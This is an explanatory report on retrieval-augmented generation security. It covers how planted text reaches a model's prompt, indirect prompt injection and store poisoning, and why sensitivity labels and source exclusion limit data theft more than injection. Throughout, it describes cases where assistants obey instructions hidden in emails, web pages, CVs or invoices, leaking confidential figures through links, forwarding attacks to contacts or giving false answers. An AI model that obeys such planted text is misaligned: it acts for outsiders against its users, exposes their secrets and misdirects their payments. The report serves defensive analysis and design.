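# Sensitivity labels and source exclusion as limits on injected text in retrieval-augmented generation

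## How retrieved text reaches a model and can carry instructions

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by searching a store of documents and adding the best-matching passages to a language model's prompt, along with the question. The model can then use information that was not in its training data, such as a company's own files or last week's news. Workplace assistants and web-search chatbots work this way. This method is a security weakness because anyone who can write to a place the system searches can get text into the model's prompt, and that text may be false or contain instructions.

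Organisations use sensitivity labels and source exclusion, among other measures, to control what reaches the model. A sensitivity label records how much harm disclosing a document would do, and so who may read it. Source exclusion is a rule outside the model that keeps a source, or a class of documents, out of the prompt. Both can protect secrets, but how well they protect the model from an attacker's text is less clear and depends on how that text gets from a document into the prompt.

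### From documents to a prompt

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted a model whose knowledge people could update by replacing documents instead of retraining. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and built a search over them. Commercial systems now draw on much messier material, but the steps are largely the same.

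The system starts by collecting documents. A source is any place it retrieves them from, such as a mailbox, a file site, a database or the web. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, draws on emails, files, chats, meetings and the public web, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*. Anyone who has the address can send text to a mailbox, whereas a file site may hold only what employees wrote.

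Next, the system cuts each document into chunks, the passages that it indexes and retrieves as units. In OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and shares 400 tokens with the chunk before it. Because of this overlap, a sentence cut off at the edge of one chunk usually appears whole in a neighbouring one.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and measures how close it lies to the chunks. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe cosine similarity as the most widely used measure. For two vectors u and v it is

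cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a result between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction.

Because the vectors represent meaning, the closest chunk may not share any words with the question. In OpenAI's example, someone asks when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% despite having no keywords in common with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most keywords and scores 28%.

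The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, the "top k", and drops the rest. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write this step compactly. For a question Q and each text Tᵢ in the store, the score is

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

where f_Q and f_T are the functions that turn the question and the text into vectors, and Sim is the similarity measure. Retrieval returns the k texts with the largest S. The only inputs are the wording of the question and the wording of the text. Who wrote the text, and who may read it, play no part in the score, so a system that is to take account of either needs a separate rule.

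Finally, the system assembles the prompt. Lewis and colleagues joined the retrieved passage to the question and gave the model the combined text. Current systems usually add the operator's standing instructions as well. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* notes that the search supplies input to the prompt and does not train the model. A passage therefore affects an answer only if it enters the context, which is why control over retrieval can work as a defence.

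Some newer systems search several times for one question. In Microsoft's "agentic retrieval" for developers, a language model breaks a complex question into smaller sub-queries. The system runs these in parallel, re-ranks each set of results, and merges the best ones for the model that writes the answer. A passage that would rank too low for the original question can still reach that model if it ranks high enough for one of the sub-queries.

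### The Project Heron example

Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant how Project Heron is going. The employee has permission to open every document involved. The search finds five candidate documents, each a single chunk for simplicity, and the assistant retrieves the top three (k = 3).

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Email from an outside supplier | 0.86 | Yes |
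| Internal project note | 0.83 | Yes |
| Board paper labelled Highly Confidential | 0.81 | Yes |
| Public web page | 0.74 | No |
| Internal HR policy | 0.41 | No |

The email, the project note and the board paper enter the context together, so text from someone outside the firm is now in the same prompt as one of the firm's most closely held documents. All three are about Project Heron, and the ranking has picked the most relevant passages, as its designers intended.

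The supplier's email would have entered the context with any score above 0.74, the score of the web page that would otherwise have taken third place. Stricter selection would not keep the email out. With k = 2, the board paper drops out and the email stays. Developers can also set a minimum score, but a minimum of 0.85 would leave the email as the only passage in the context.

Real assistants mix sources in the same way. Microsoft describes an index for Copilot that covers the user's mailbox and files on the organisation's shared sites. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the index, adds what it finds to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the language model. It shows users only content that they already have permission to see. In the Heron case that check removes nothing, because the employee has permission to read both the board paper and the email.

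### Why the model may follow what it retrieves

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than a model's user or operator plants instructions in content that the model later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions" and so lets people attack a model without using the chat window. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user.

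Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and on mock applications that could search, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. The mock applications used prepared content and contacted no real systems. Planted instructions steered the model in both settings, and in most cases the effect lasted for the whole conversation. Bing Chat also followed instructions from a web page that its filters would have caught if a user had typed them. These were demonstrations without success rates, and the models are now several generations old, but the cause the researchers identified still exists.

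In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting language models to have a cure like the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can treat whatever fills the blanks only as data. David C says a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden line are both just earlier text.

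Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point mathematically. A language model turns every token into a vector by means of a single shared table, so a given word gets the same vector whether the operator or an outsider wrote it. Imagine a detector that sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, when the two are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any detector could reach is

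P = ½ (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of vectors from trusted text differs from that of vectors from untrusted text. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A TV of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5%, and the error reaches zero only when TV is 1.

Shared vocabulary rules out a TV of 1 for the first layer of vectors. For the deeper layers, where the network has already mixed in position and surrounding text, the proof assumes an overlap without deriving it, so the result there depends on that assumption. The theorem also concerns guarantees, so a model could resist nearly every attack in practice and still fall under it. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce a separation, for instance by leaving decisions about tools to a mechanism outside the model. Source exclusion also works from outside the model,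 but earlier, by limiting what text enters it.

There is evidence that the overlap in the deeper layers is real. Chat models get some indication of who wrote what from special tags that divide the context into roles such as system, user and tool output. Developers train the models to follow instructions from some roles and not from others. In agent systems, a retrieved web page arrives as tool output, which the model should use as information but not obey. To test whether models keep track of these tags, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states while it processed identical passages under different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text that sounded like a user's message but carried the tag for tool output.

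Although the text was tagged as tool output, the classifiers gave it only a roughly 9 to 20% probability of being tool output, depending on the model, and mostly classed it as the user's own. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Marking outside text within the prompt can therefore make an attack harder, but it does not reliably prevent one.

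The word "injected" has a neutral and a hostile sense in this field. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses "injected context" neutrally, for any text that retrieval adds to the prompt. In "prompt injection", the word refers to hostile instructions. All three passages in the Heron prompt are injected in the neutral sense. If the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, has hidden an order to the assistant in the email, the email is also an injection in the hostile sense. Source exclusion limits injected text in the neutral sense, so it stops hostile instructions only when they are in text that the rule excludes.

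### The attacker and the three harms

The attacker can write to at least one source but cannot query the assistant. An outsider can email an employee, publish a web page or edit a public wiki. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds two more routes, product reviews and support tickets, which many firms routinely feed into their document stores. The paper also points out that the attacker can plant text long before anyone asks the relevant question, that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and that a defence which inspects only the user's message will miss the planted text. Insiders can plant text too, as Zou and colleagues note, so internal sources are not automatically safe.

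An attacker in this position cannot see the other text in the store, but the planted text must outrank it to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues found that hostile text that had not been tuned for retrieval never came up for natural questions in 11 standard document collections. However, an attacker can tune the text so that it is retrieved, so a high similarity score does not show that a passage is trustworthy.

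Researchers have studied how to plant content before retrieval far more than how to defend against it at that stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 involve planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 that mainly present defences address that stage, by checking where stored content came from or by cleaning it up.

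A successful attack can do three kinds of harm: a false or slanted answer, stolen data, or an unwanted action.

Planted text can cause a false answer without containing an instruction. In one test, Zou and colleagues added five misleading passages per question to a store of about 2.7 million clean texts and obtained the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the attack does not depend on a model following instructions. If the supplier's email gives a wrong delivery date for Project Heron, an assistant that ignores every planted instruction may still repeat the date. Planted text can also make an assistant refuse to answer, which Xu and colleagues classify separately as an attack on availability.

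To steal data, an attacker also needs a secret within the model's reach and an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data in the context can get to an outsider, such as a sent message or a link. The Heron prompt already contains a secret in the board paper. An instruction in the email could direct the model to copy figures from that paper into a link to the attacker's server, much as in EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that has since been repaired. The attacker doesn't need access to the board paper because the assistant uses the employee's access on the employee's behalf.

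Once an assistant has tools for tasks such as sending email, changing files or placing orders, injected instructions can cause it to take unwanted actions. Greshake and colleagues showed a mock email assistant that read a message containing planted instructions, looked through the user's address book and forwarded the instructions to the contacts in it, where they could affect other assistants. David C advises designers of such systems to assume that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

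## Two properties of a document: who may read it and who may have written it

A sensitivity label records only who may read a document. A document also needs a separate integrity label, which records who could have written or altered it and so how far it may be trusted. The Project Heron prompt contains both a board paper that needs protection because few people should read it and a supplier's email that is a risk because almost anyone could have written it.

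An integrity label has to cover everyone who could have sent the email, even if the name on it is genuine. The label doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so an honest supplier's accurate email still counts as untrusted, while a board paper counts as trusted even if it is full of mistakes.

### Where the two kinds of label come from

Both labels come from work done for the US military in the 1970s, when people with different security clearances were starting to share computers. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973), working at the Air Force research contractor MITRE, wanted to guarantee that no "compromise" could occur in a computer system. They defined compromise as access to information by someone without the right clearance or without a need to know. The basic rule of their model is that nobody may read a document classified above their own clearance. Landwehr shortened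 this to "no read up" in a 1981 survey of formal security models.

That rule does not stop a leak through a program. Suppose an officer with Secret clearance runs a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but secretly leaks data. If it can read Secret files and write to Unclassified ones, it can copy Secret text into an Unclassified file, which anyone can then read without breaking the rule. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained that the system's record of the file's level would then be wrong and the system would have lost control of the information. The model therefore has a second rule, "no write down", which forbids a program from writing to a file below the level at which it is working. Bell exempted programs shown to be trustworthy. An assistant that read the board paper and then emailed the supplier would break this rule.

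Neither rule restricts writing upwards. In Landwehr's account of the model, a program may add text to a file it cannot read if the file's level is at least as high as its own, so an Unclassified program may add text to a Secret file. This does not harm secrecy, because the information only moves to people with higher clearance, but readers of the Secret file can no longer be sure where its contents came from.

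*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977), another MITRE report, addresses improper changes to data. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many people consult it for routine work, but military logistics programs depend on it in an emergency, so everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it. A high security level would shut out ordinary readers, and a low one would leave the routes open to tampering. Biba therefore gave each document a second level, an integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage would do.

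Biba's strict integrity policy reverses the two secrecy rules. A program may alter only material at or below its own integrity level, which prevents direct sabotage, such as a careless or hostile program overwriting the routes. It may read only material at or above its own level, which prevents indirect sabotage, where a sound program does damage by relying on corrupted data or borrowed code. Indirect prompt injection is of the second kind, since the attacker changes only what the assistant reads. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) also treat injection as a failure of integrity in *RTBAS*, their defence for AI agents.

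Biba's integrity level measures how much a document matters, which is not quite the same as who could have altered it. A variant in the same report, the "level of corruption", comes closer. It blocks nothing and keeps a running mark for auditors. When a program s reads a document o, the program's mark changes, and when it writes to a document, the document's mark changes:

after reading: mark(s) = min(mark(s), mark(o))

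after writing: mark(o) = min(mark(s), mark(o))

If a program marked 3 reads a document marked 1, the program's mark drops to 1. If it then edits a document marked 3, that document's mark drops to 1 as well. So a document's mark shows the lowest integrity of anything that could have gone into it.

### Ordering and combining labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), published a year before Biba's report, provides mathematics that suits both kinds of label. The paper addresses secrets that escape indirectly, for instance when users collaborate or when a program reveals information without copying it. If a program sets a public value to 0 only when a secret value is 0, anyone who sees the public value change learns something about the secret. Denning's model therefore tracks where information flows instead of checking each access separately.

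The model has a set of labels and a relation between them. In current notation, A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, so B is at least as strict as A. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, because otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what it may not do in one. Some pairs of labels have no order. Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow into a file marked for medical records, or for medical and financial records together, but not into one marked for financial records alone. Financial information likewise may not flow into a file marked for medical records alone, so neither label is stricter than the other.

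When a program combines information labeled A with information labeled B, the result gets the join of the two labels, written A ⊔ B. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For example, a report that uses medical and financial records gets the label "medical and financial", and adding "criminal" would restrict it unnecessarily. A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a join and also a strictest label that is at most as strict as both.

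Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give versions of both labels for AI agents. The simplest have two levels each:

- For sensitivity, public (L) ⊑ secret (H), so L ⊔ H = H.
- For integrity, trusted (T) ⊑ untrusted (U), so T ⊔ U = U.

"Untrusted" is the higher of the two integrity labels because trusted text may go anywhere that untrusted text may go, but not the other way round. A summary takes the higher of its sources' labels, so a summary of the HR policy and the board paper is secret, like the board paper, and a summary of the project note and the supplier's email is untrusted, like the email.

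More detailed labels list people. A sensitivity label becomes the set R of people who may read the document, and an integrity label becomes the set W of people who could have written it. The joins are

R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂

W₁ ⊔ W₂ = W₁ ∪ W₂

Readers intersect because a summary could reveal either of its inputs, so only people who may read both should see it. Writers unite because anyone who could have altered either input could have affected the summary. A sensitivity label gets stricter as its set shrinks, and an integrity label gets stricter as its set grows. Suppose the Heron documents have these readers and writers:

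| Document | May read it | Could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Project note | Project manager, engineer, finance director | Project manager, engineer |
| Board paper | Project manager, finance director, chair | Finance director, chair |
| Summary of both | Project manager, finance director | Project manager, engineer, finance director, chair |

The engineer and the chair may each read only one of the two documents, so neither may read the summary, but both could have influenced it. Only the project manager and the supplier may read the supplier's email, but anyone with the address could have sent it. If the summary also covers that email, only the project manager may read it, but anyone with the address could have influenced it.

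A document needs one label of each kind, so its full label is a pair. With two levels for each label, there are four pairs. Trusted and public is the least strict, and untrusted and secret is the strictest. The board paper is secret and trusted, the web page is public and untrusted, and neither pair is stricter than the other. A single scale would have to rank one above the other, so it cannot replace the two labels.

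### The Heron documents and some harder cases

For the Heron documents, let "sensitive" mean labelled Confidential or higher, and "untrusted" mean that someone outside the firm could have written the text.

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Not sensitive** | Internal project note, internal HR policy | Supplier's email, public web page |
| **Sensitive** | Board paper | None so far |

Costa and colleagues illustrate their threat model with a corporate database, which is confidential and trusted, and the public web, which is public and untrusted. These are in opposite corners of the table. The project note and the HR policy are in neither corner, since they are trusted but not sensitive. If every document were in one of those two corners, either label would predict the other and a firm would need only one.

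Suppose the firm bars sensitive documents from retrieval. The board paper disappears from the prompt, so an attacker can no longer steal its figures that way, but the supplier's email stays. If the system removes the board paper before ranking the candidates, the public web page moves up to third place with its score of 0.74. The context then holds two passages that outsiders could have written instead of one.

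A supplier's contract labelled Confidential would fill the empty cell, because disclosure would hurt the firm and people outside the firm drafted much of the text. Barring sensitive documents keeps the contract out of the prompt and so closes one route for injection, but only because the contract happens to be sensitive. If someone lowered its label after the deal became public, the contract could be retrieved again, even though outsiders wrote much of it. A lawyer's review might justify more trust in the terms, but it does not change who wrote them, and the lawyer could miss a line hidden from human readers, as in the CV example.

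Untrusted text is harder to spot in a staff note that quotes an outside email. The file's properties name an employee as author, and the file sits in a folder where only staff can write, so a label based on either would not reflect the outside text or any instruction hidden in it. By the join, the note's possible writers are the employee and everyone who could have sent the email, so the note is untrusted. The firm could keep more of the note usable by labelling its parts separately. Zhong and colleagues' agent system allows a single message to contain regions with different labels. A retrieval system could do the same for chunks, as long as it marked every chunk that contained any of the pasted text.

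Whether a firm can trust an internal wiki that all staff can edit depends on which attackers it is worried about. The wiki is trusted if the attackers are outsiders, but not if they include a disgruntled employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. If the firm labels each document as either trusted or untrusted, it has to decide which attackers to consider when it assigns the label. It can instead record who may edit the document ("all staff") and leave that decision to whoever writes the retrieval rule.

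The set of possible writers can also be larger than the wiki's current list of editors. Biba discussed this problem in Multics, an operating system in which anyone who could modify a directory could also give themselves access to its files. He suggested a tool to list everyone who might gain access to a file, not just those who already had it. For the wiki, such a list would also include administrators and anyone who can appoint new editors. Former editors belong in the set too, since their text may still be there.

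### Why excluding sensitive documents leaves injection open

These distinctions lead to an argument about what a firm gains when it excludes documents by sensitivity:

1. To inject text through retrieval, an attacker must be able to write to a source that the system searches.
2. A sensitivity label records the harm that disclosure would do. It does not record who could have written the document.
3. Sources that outsiders can write to mostly carry low sensitivity labels, or none.
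4. Excluding documents by sensitivity therefore limits what an attacker can steal but leaves most of the routes for injection open.

The first premise follows from how retrieval works, and the write access can be ordinary. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an attacker uses a payment service as any customer would, sending the victim a small payment with instructions in its description, which an assistant later reads while checking recent transactions. Attackers can also inject text outside retrieval. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, also consider an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools and plants text in the tool's name or description, which no rule about documents would affect.

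Permission checks on readers do not prevent injection, because injection depends on write access. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, notes that leaking a secret requires reading it first, but introducing low-integrity information does not require reading anything. The supplier can therefore inject text without opening any of the firm's files.

The second premise is true by definition. Biba made the same point about the older military labels, saying that the criteria for a document's security level are quite different from those for its integrity level.

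The third premise is a generalisation about organisations, and it is the weakest of the three. It is plausible because outsiders usually already know the text they send in or publish, so its disclosure would seldom do the firm much harm. Public web pages and product reviews are clear cases. Exceptions include the supplier's contract and a support ticket in which a customer describes a medical condition. Costa and colleagues' contrast between the corporate database and the web illustrates the premise but does not measure how often it holds.

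A firm can check the premise for its own documents. Let W be the set of searchable documents that outsiders could have written, and S the set that the firm excludes as sensitive. The share of outsider-writable documents that the exclusion removes is

|W ∩ S| / |W|

In the Heron case, W contains the email and the web page, and S contains the board paper, so the share is 0 out of 2. Adding the supplier's contract to both sets makes the share 1 out of 3. Even a high share would be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers choose where to write. If the firm excluded 95% of the documents that outsiders could have written but still searched the mailbox, an attacker would send an email.

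Sensitive stores may also tend to be better guarded against outside writing, since the same locked-down site often restricts both reading and editing. Biba thought that someone trusted not to reveal information was unlikely to alter it maliciously. Military clearances could therefore serve both purposes for people, since "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided". Biba did not extend this to documents, and the transport database shows why.

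The objection also weakens the case for excluding sensitive documents as a defence against injection. If sensitive documents are the best guarded, excluding them removes the text that an attacker is least likely to have tampered with, and the remaining documents are on average less trustworthy. Limits on who can read a document also don't reliably come with limits on who can write to it. The Bell–LaPadula rules let a program with low clearance add text to a highly classified file. Similarly, a firm may run a confidential complaints mailbox that only two people can read but anyone can write to.

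Removing secrets leaves an attacker who takes over the assistant with nothing to steal, but planted text can also produce false answers and unwanted actions. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to retrieve an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. The agent does what the user asked, in the right order, and the money goes to the attacker, who needed no secret. The invoice in their example also contains a malicious instruction, but the false account number alone would be enough to redirect the payment.

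Costa and colleagues make the same distinction for the actions of agents. Their confidentiality rule lets an agent send information only to people who may read it. They note that this rule limits what an attack can disclose but does not prevent injection on its own, since untrusted text can still influence which actions the agent takes. An integrity rule alone does not prevent improper disclosure, because a model can misread a request and send the board paper to the wrong person even when every document in the context is trusted.

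## How documents get sensitivity labels and lose them

A rule that keeps Highly Confidential documents out of retrieval works only on documents that have that label in the search index. The board paper in the Heron example has it because somebody applied it. Other documents that should have a label never get one, and some labels are lost between the file and the index.

Microsoft's data protection software, Purview, lets each organisation define its own labels. The example scheme in Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* has five: Personal, Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential. Administrators rank the labels, and a document can have only one from its organisation at a time. A label may only mark the document, or it may also add a watermark or encrypt the file and limit who can open it and copy from it. Purview writes the label into the file's metadata, so it stays with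 the file wherever someone moves it. The label applies to the whole file, not to individual passages.

### Who sets a label and who can lower it

The author can choose a label from a menu in Word, Excel or Outlook. Authors often know things that the text doesn't reveal, such as that the board hasn't yet announced a delay. But they also forget to label documents, or choose the wrong label. An organisation can require a label before people save a file or send an email, but Microsoft warns that this leads to inaccurate labels if users have no training. Microsoft also reports that labelling works noticeably less well when users have more than five main labels.

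When nobody chooses a label, a default can apply. Mat-Su Borough, a local government in Alaska, labels every email General unless the sender changes the label, according to its *Microsoft Purview Sensitivity Labels*. If an attachment has a higher label, the email takes that label.

A default label can also depend on where a file is stored. In SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, an administrator can set a default label for a document library. Microsoft explains that this default replaces a lower label that software applied, but never one that a person chose. If the finance director had marked the board paper Public by mistake, saving it in a library with a Highly Confidential default would not correct the error.

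The third method is automatic classification, in which software inspects a document's content and applies a label or recommends one to the user. For example, Mat-Su Borough's system recommends Confidential when it detects financial data.

Lowering a label is fairly easy. By default, Purview prompts users for a reason when they remove a label or replace it with a lower one, but in Office apps the prompt appears only once per session. If the label encrypts the file, the user also needs sufficient rights to change it. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee tells staff that they may remove a label if they decide that sharing the document with an outsider carries no risk. Purview records each change and the reason for it, and Microsoft says that organisations can treat downgrades as a sign that a user is a risk. These records help investigators, but an assistant could retrieve the document before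 anyone looks at them.

Outside senders may label documents too. If the Heron supplier marks its contract Confidential under its own scheme, the firm's staff won't see that label in their apps, and Microsoft says Copilot cannot read it either. The firm could still use the sender's marking to help choose its own label. Microsoft's guidance for Australian government agencies lists markings from external organisations among the signals that software can use to recommend a local label.

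It makes sense to let a sender's marking raise a document's label but not lower it. A supplier knows which of its contract terms are secret, and if it is too cautious, the main problem is that the firm's staff have more trouble finding the contract. If a sender's "Public" marking could override the firm's own label, outsiders could remove protection from documents that also contain the firm's secrets. Raising labels automatically also has a drawback, because a sender could mark a complaint Highly Confidential to keep it out of the assistant's answers. The firm can avoid this by having the system recommend the higher label and an employee confirm it. The sender's marking doesn't show whether the text is safe for a model to read, since an attacker can choose any marking.

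### Automatic classification and its errors

The simplest classifiers look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a credit card number. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports that 48 patterns correctly identified 84% of documents containing credentials such as passwords, but none of the 100 confidential documents. A language model trained for the task identified all 100 and wrongly flagged 2% of safe files. Four general-purpose models from 2025, given instructions but no special training, wrongly flagged between 22% and 63% of them.

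These results came from 1,000 synthetic documents, and more than half of the trained model's training examples were also synthetic, so the model could do worse on real files. Two reviewers checked 200 documents from this test and a second test, and Dobrovolskyi reports that the answer key was wrong in 15 of the 25 cases where it differed from the trained model's answer.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many wrong labels, because most documents are not restricted. Suppose a firm has 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are truly restricted, and a classifier flags 90% of the restricted documents and 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 1,800 documents, misses 200, and wrongly flags 980. About 65% of the 2,780 flagged documents are truly restricted.

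In general, if p is the share of documents that are restricted, r the share of those that the classifier finds (its recall), and f the share of other documents that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged documents that are truly restricted (its precision) is

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Precision therefore depends on how common restricted documents are, so a classifier will have much higher precision on a test set where half the documents are sensitive than in an ordinary firm.

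*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on a test set of 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Officials had assigned the labels, and 52% of the cables are sensitive. The best model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which achieved 86.7% recall and 92.2% precision. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive cables. A follow-up on the same cables, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), combined several models and raised recall to 93.5%, but wrongly flagged about 11% of the non-sensitive cables.

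The table applies these rates to the imaginary firm.

| | Illustrative classifier | BERT | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Other documents wrongly flagged | 1% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Restricted documents missed, of 2,000 | 200 | 267 | 129 |
| Documents wrongly flagged, of 98,000 | 980 | about 7,900 | about 10,900 |
| Flagged documents that are truly restricted | 65% | 18% | 15% |

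The combined system misses about half as many restricted documents as BERT but wrongly flags about 3,000 more harmless ones. The assistant can still retrieve a restricted document that the system misses, and it can lose a useful source when the system flags a harmless one. A firm can reduce one type of error by changing the classifier's threshold for flagging a document, but the other type will increase. The table applies the error rates for diplomatic cables to a company's files, and nobody has tested whether these models have the same rates on such files.

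Some published accuracy figures are inflated because the test documents contain clues to their own labels. Many of the cables Zainab and colleagues used still had markings in the text, such as "(S)" for Secret at the start of a paragraph. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99% accurate with these markings and 86% accurate after the researchers removed them. A firm needs a classifier most for documents that nobody has marked, so the lower figure is more relevant.

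Classifiers may also process only part of a document. BERT processed at most the first 256 tokens of each cable, although half of the sensitive cables were longer than 276 words. Dobrovolskyi's test cut documents off at 6,000 characters. A retrieval system usually indexes the whole document, so a secret on page ten that the classifier never processed could still reach the assistant. Zainab and colleagues' combined system processes the beginning and end of each cable and checks its result against a model that uses the full text.

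A document's sensitivity can depend on facts outside its text. Deliberative process privilege lets US agencies withhold internal advice that officials gave before a decision. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) asked language models to find such advice in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. The best setup for a small model that an agency could run on its own computers found 80% of the privileged sentences, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were privileged. A single sentence may not show whether the decision was still open. Similarly, the delivery date in the Heron board paper might be secret on Monday and in a press release on Tuesday, without any change to the paper's text.

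### How many sensitive documents have the right marking

The US Department of Defense, which sells no labelling tools, publishes figures on how well its staff mark sensitive but not classified information, called controlled unclassified information (CUI). Its components reviewed 48,621 documents in 2023 and 26,033 in 2024. According to the DoD CUI Program's *Training* page, 7% of the documents reviewed in 2023 and 5% in 2024 contained CUI but had no marking. Staff had also marked 1% in 2023 and 3% in 2024 as CUI when they contained none.

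The department's inspector general found that one required element, a block on the first page that gives the type of information and the office responsible, was missing much more often than the department's components had reported. The components reported that 9% of documents lacked the block in 2023 and 11% in 2024, but the inspector general's own 2023 audit found that 48% of 300 documents lacked it (DoD Office of Inspector General, *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information*, 2026). Among 40 types of document from later evaluations, 28 had no block or used an outdated marking. The inspector general did not choose either sample at random, so the true rate could be quite different, and some of the documents without a block may have had other markings.

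People typed these markings on government documents, so a company can't use them to work out how many of its files lack Purview labels. The gap between the two sets of figures is still a reason to have someone independent check a sample of documents. Counting labelled files would not be enough, because a board paper with the default label General would count as a success.

### From file to index to chunk

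Azure AI Search is Microsoft's search service for developers who build their own RAG systems. Its indexers, which read files and add their text to the index, can also copy the files' Purview labels. This feature was still in preview in the August 2026 version of the service.

The indexer needs unusually broad access. Microsoft requires an administrator to give the search service one role for reading labels and content, including encrypted content, and another for reading the organisation's label policies. The index can then hold searchable text from files encrypted at their source, so the organisation has to protect the index as carefully as the files.

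The developer must switch on label support when creating the index, because it can't be added to an existing one. The index stores each document's label as an identification number alongside the text. The number doesn't include the label's name or permissions, so an application has to look up the name in Purview to display "Highly Confidential". When someone searches, the service checks whether each document's label gives that person the right to copy its text, and leaves out the documents whose labels don't.

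If the indexer cuts documents into chunks, the developer also has to map the document's label to each chunk. Every chunk of the board paper, for example, needs the number for Highly Confidential. Microsoft warns that without this mapping, the search will not filter the chunks correctly, even if the original file has the right label.

*Build Sensitivity Label‑Aware, Secure RAG with Azure AI Search and Purview* (gia_mondragon, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, describes what happens if a firm doesn't set up label support. Files whose labels protect them, especially by encryption, may not enter the index, and the assistant then gives incomplete answers without any sign that something is missing. The search also ignores the labels on files it does index. For example, an encrypted board paper might be missing from the index, while a confidential memo with a label but no encryption could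 be retrieved like any other file.

### Where labels go missing

Old files are the most obvious gap, because a library's default label does not apply to existing files until someone edits them. Years of board papers can therefore stay unlabelled in a library that looks protected. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Apply default SharePoint library labels to data at rest* set July 2026 as the general release date for a feature to label such files, but on 22 July Microsoft still listed the feature as in development.

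Firms can also use automatic labelling policies for old files, but Microsoft limits these to 100,000 files a day, so 5 million files would take at least 50 days. PDF files get labels only if an administrator turns on support for them, and signed PDFs cannot have labels. Microsoft (2024) announced plans to extend automatic labelling to data in Azure Storage and Azure SQL databases, but put them on hold in September 2026. Azure AI Search can index files from Azure Storage, so a firm that keeps its documents there may need to label them before uploading.

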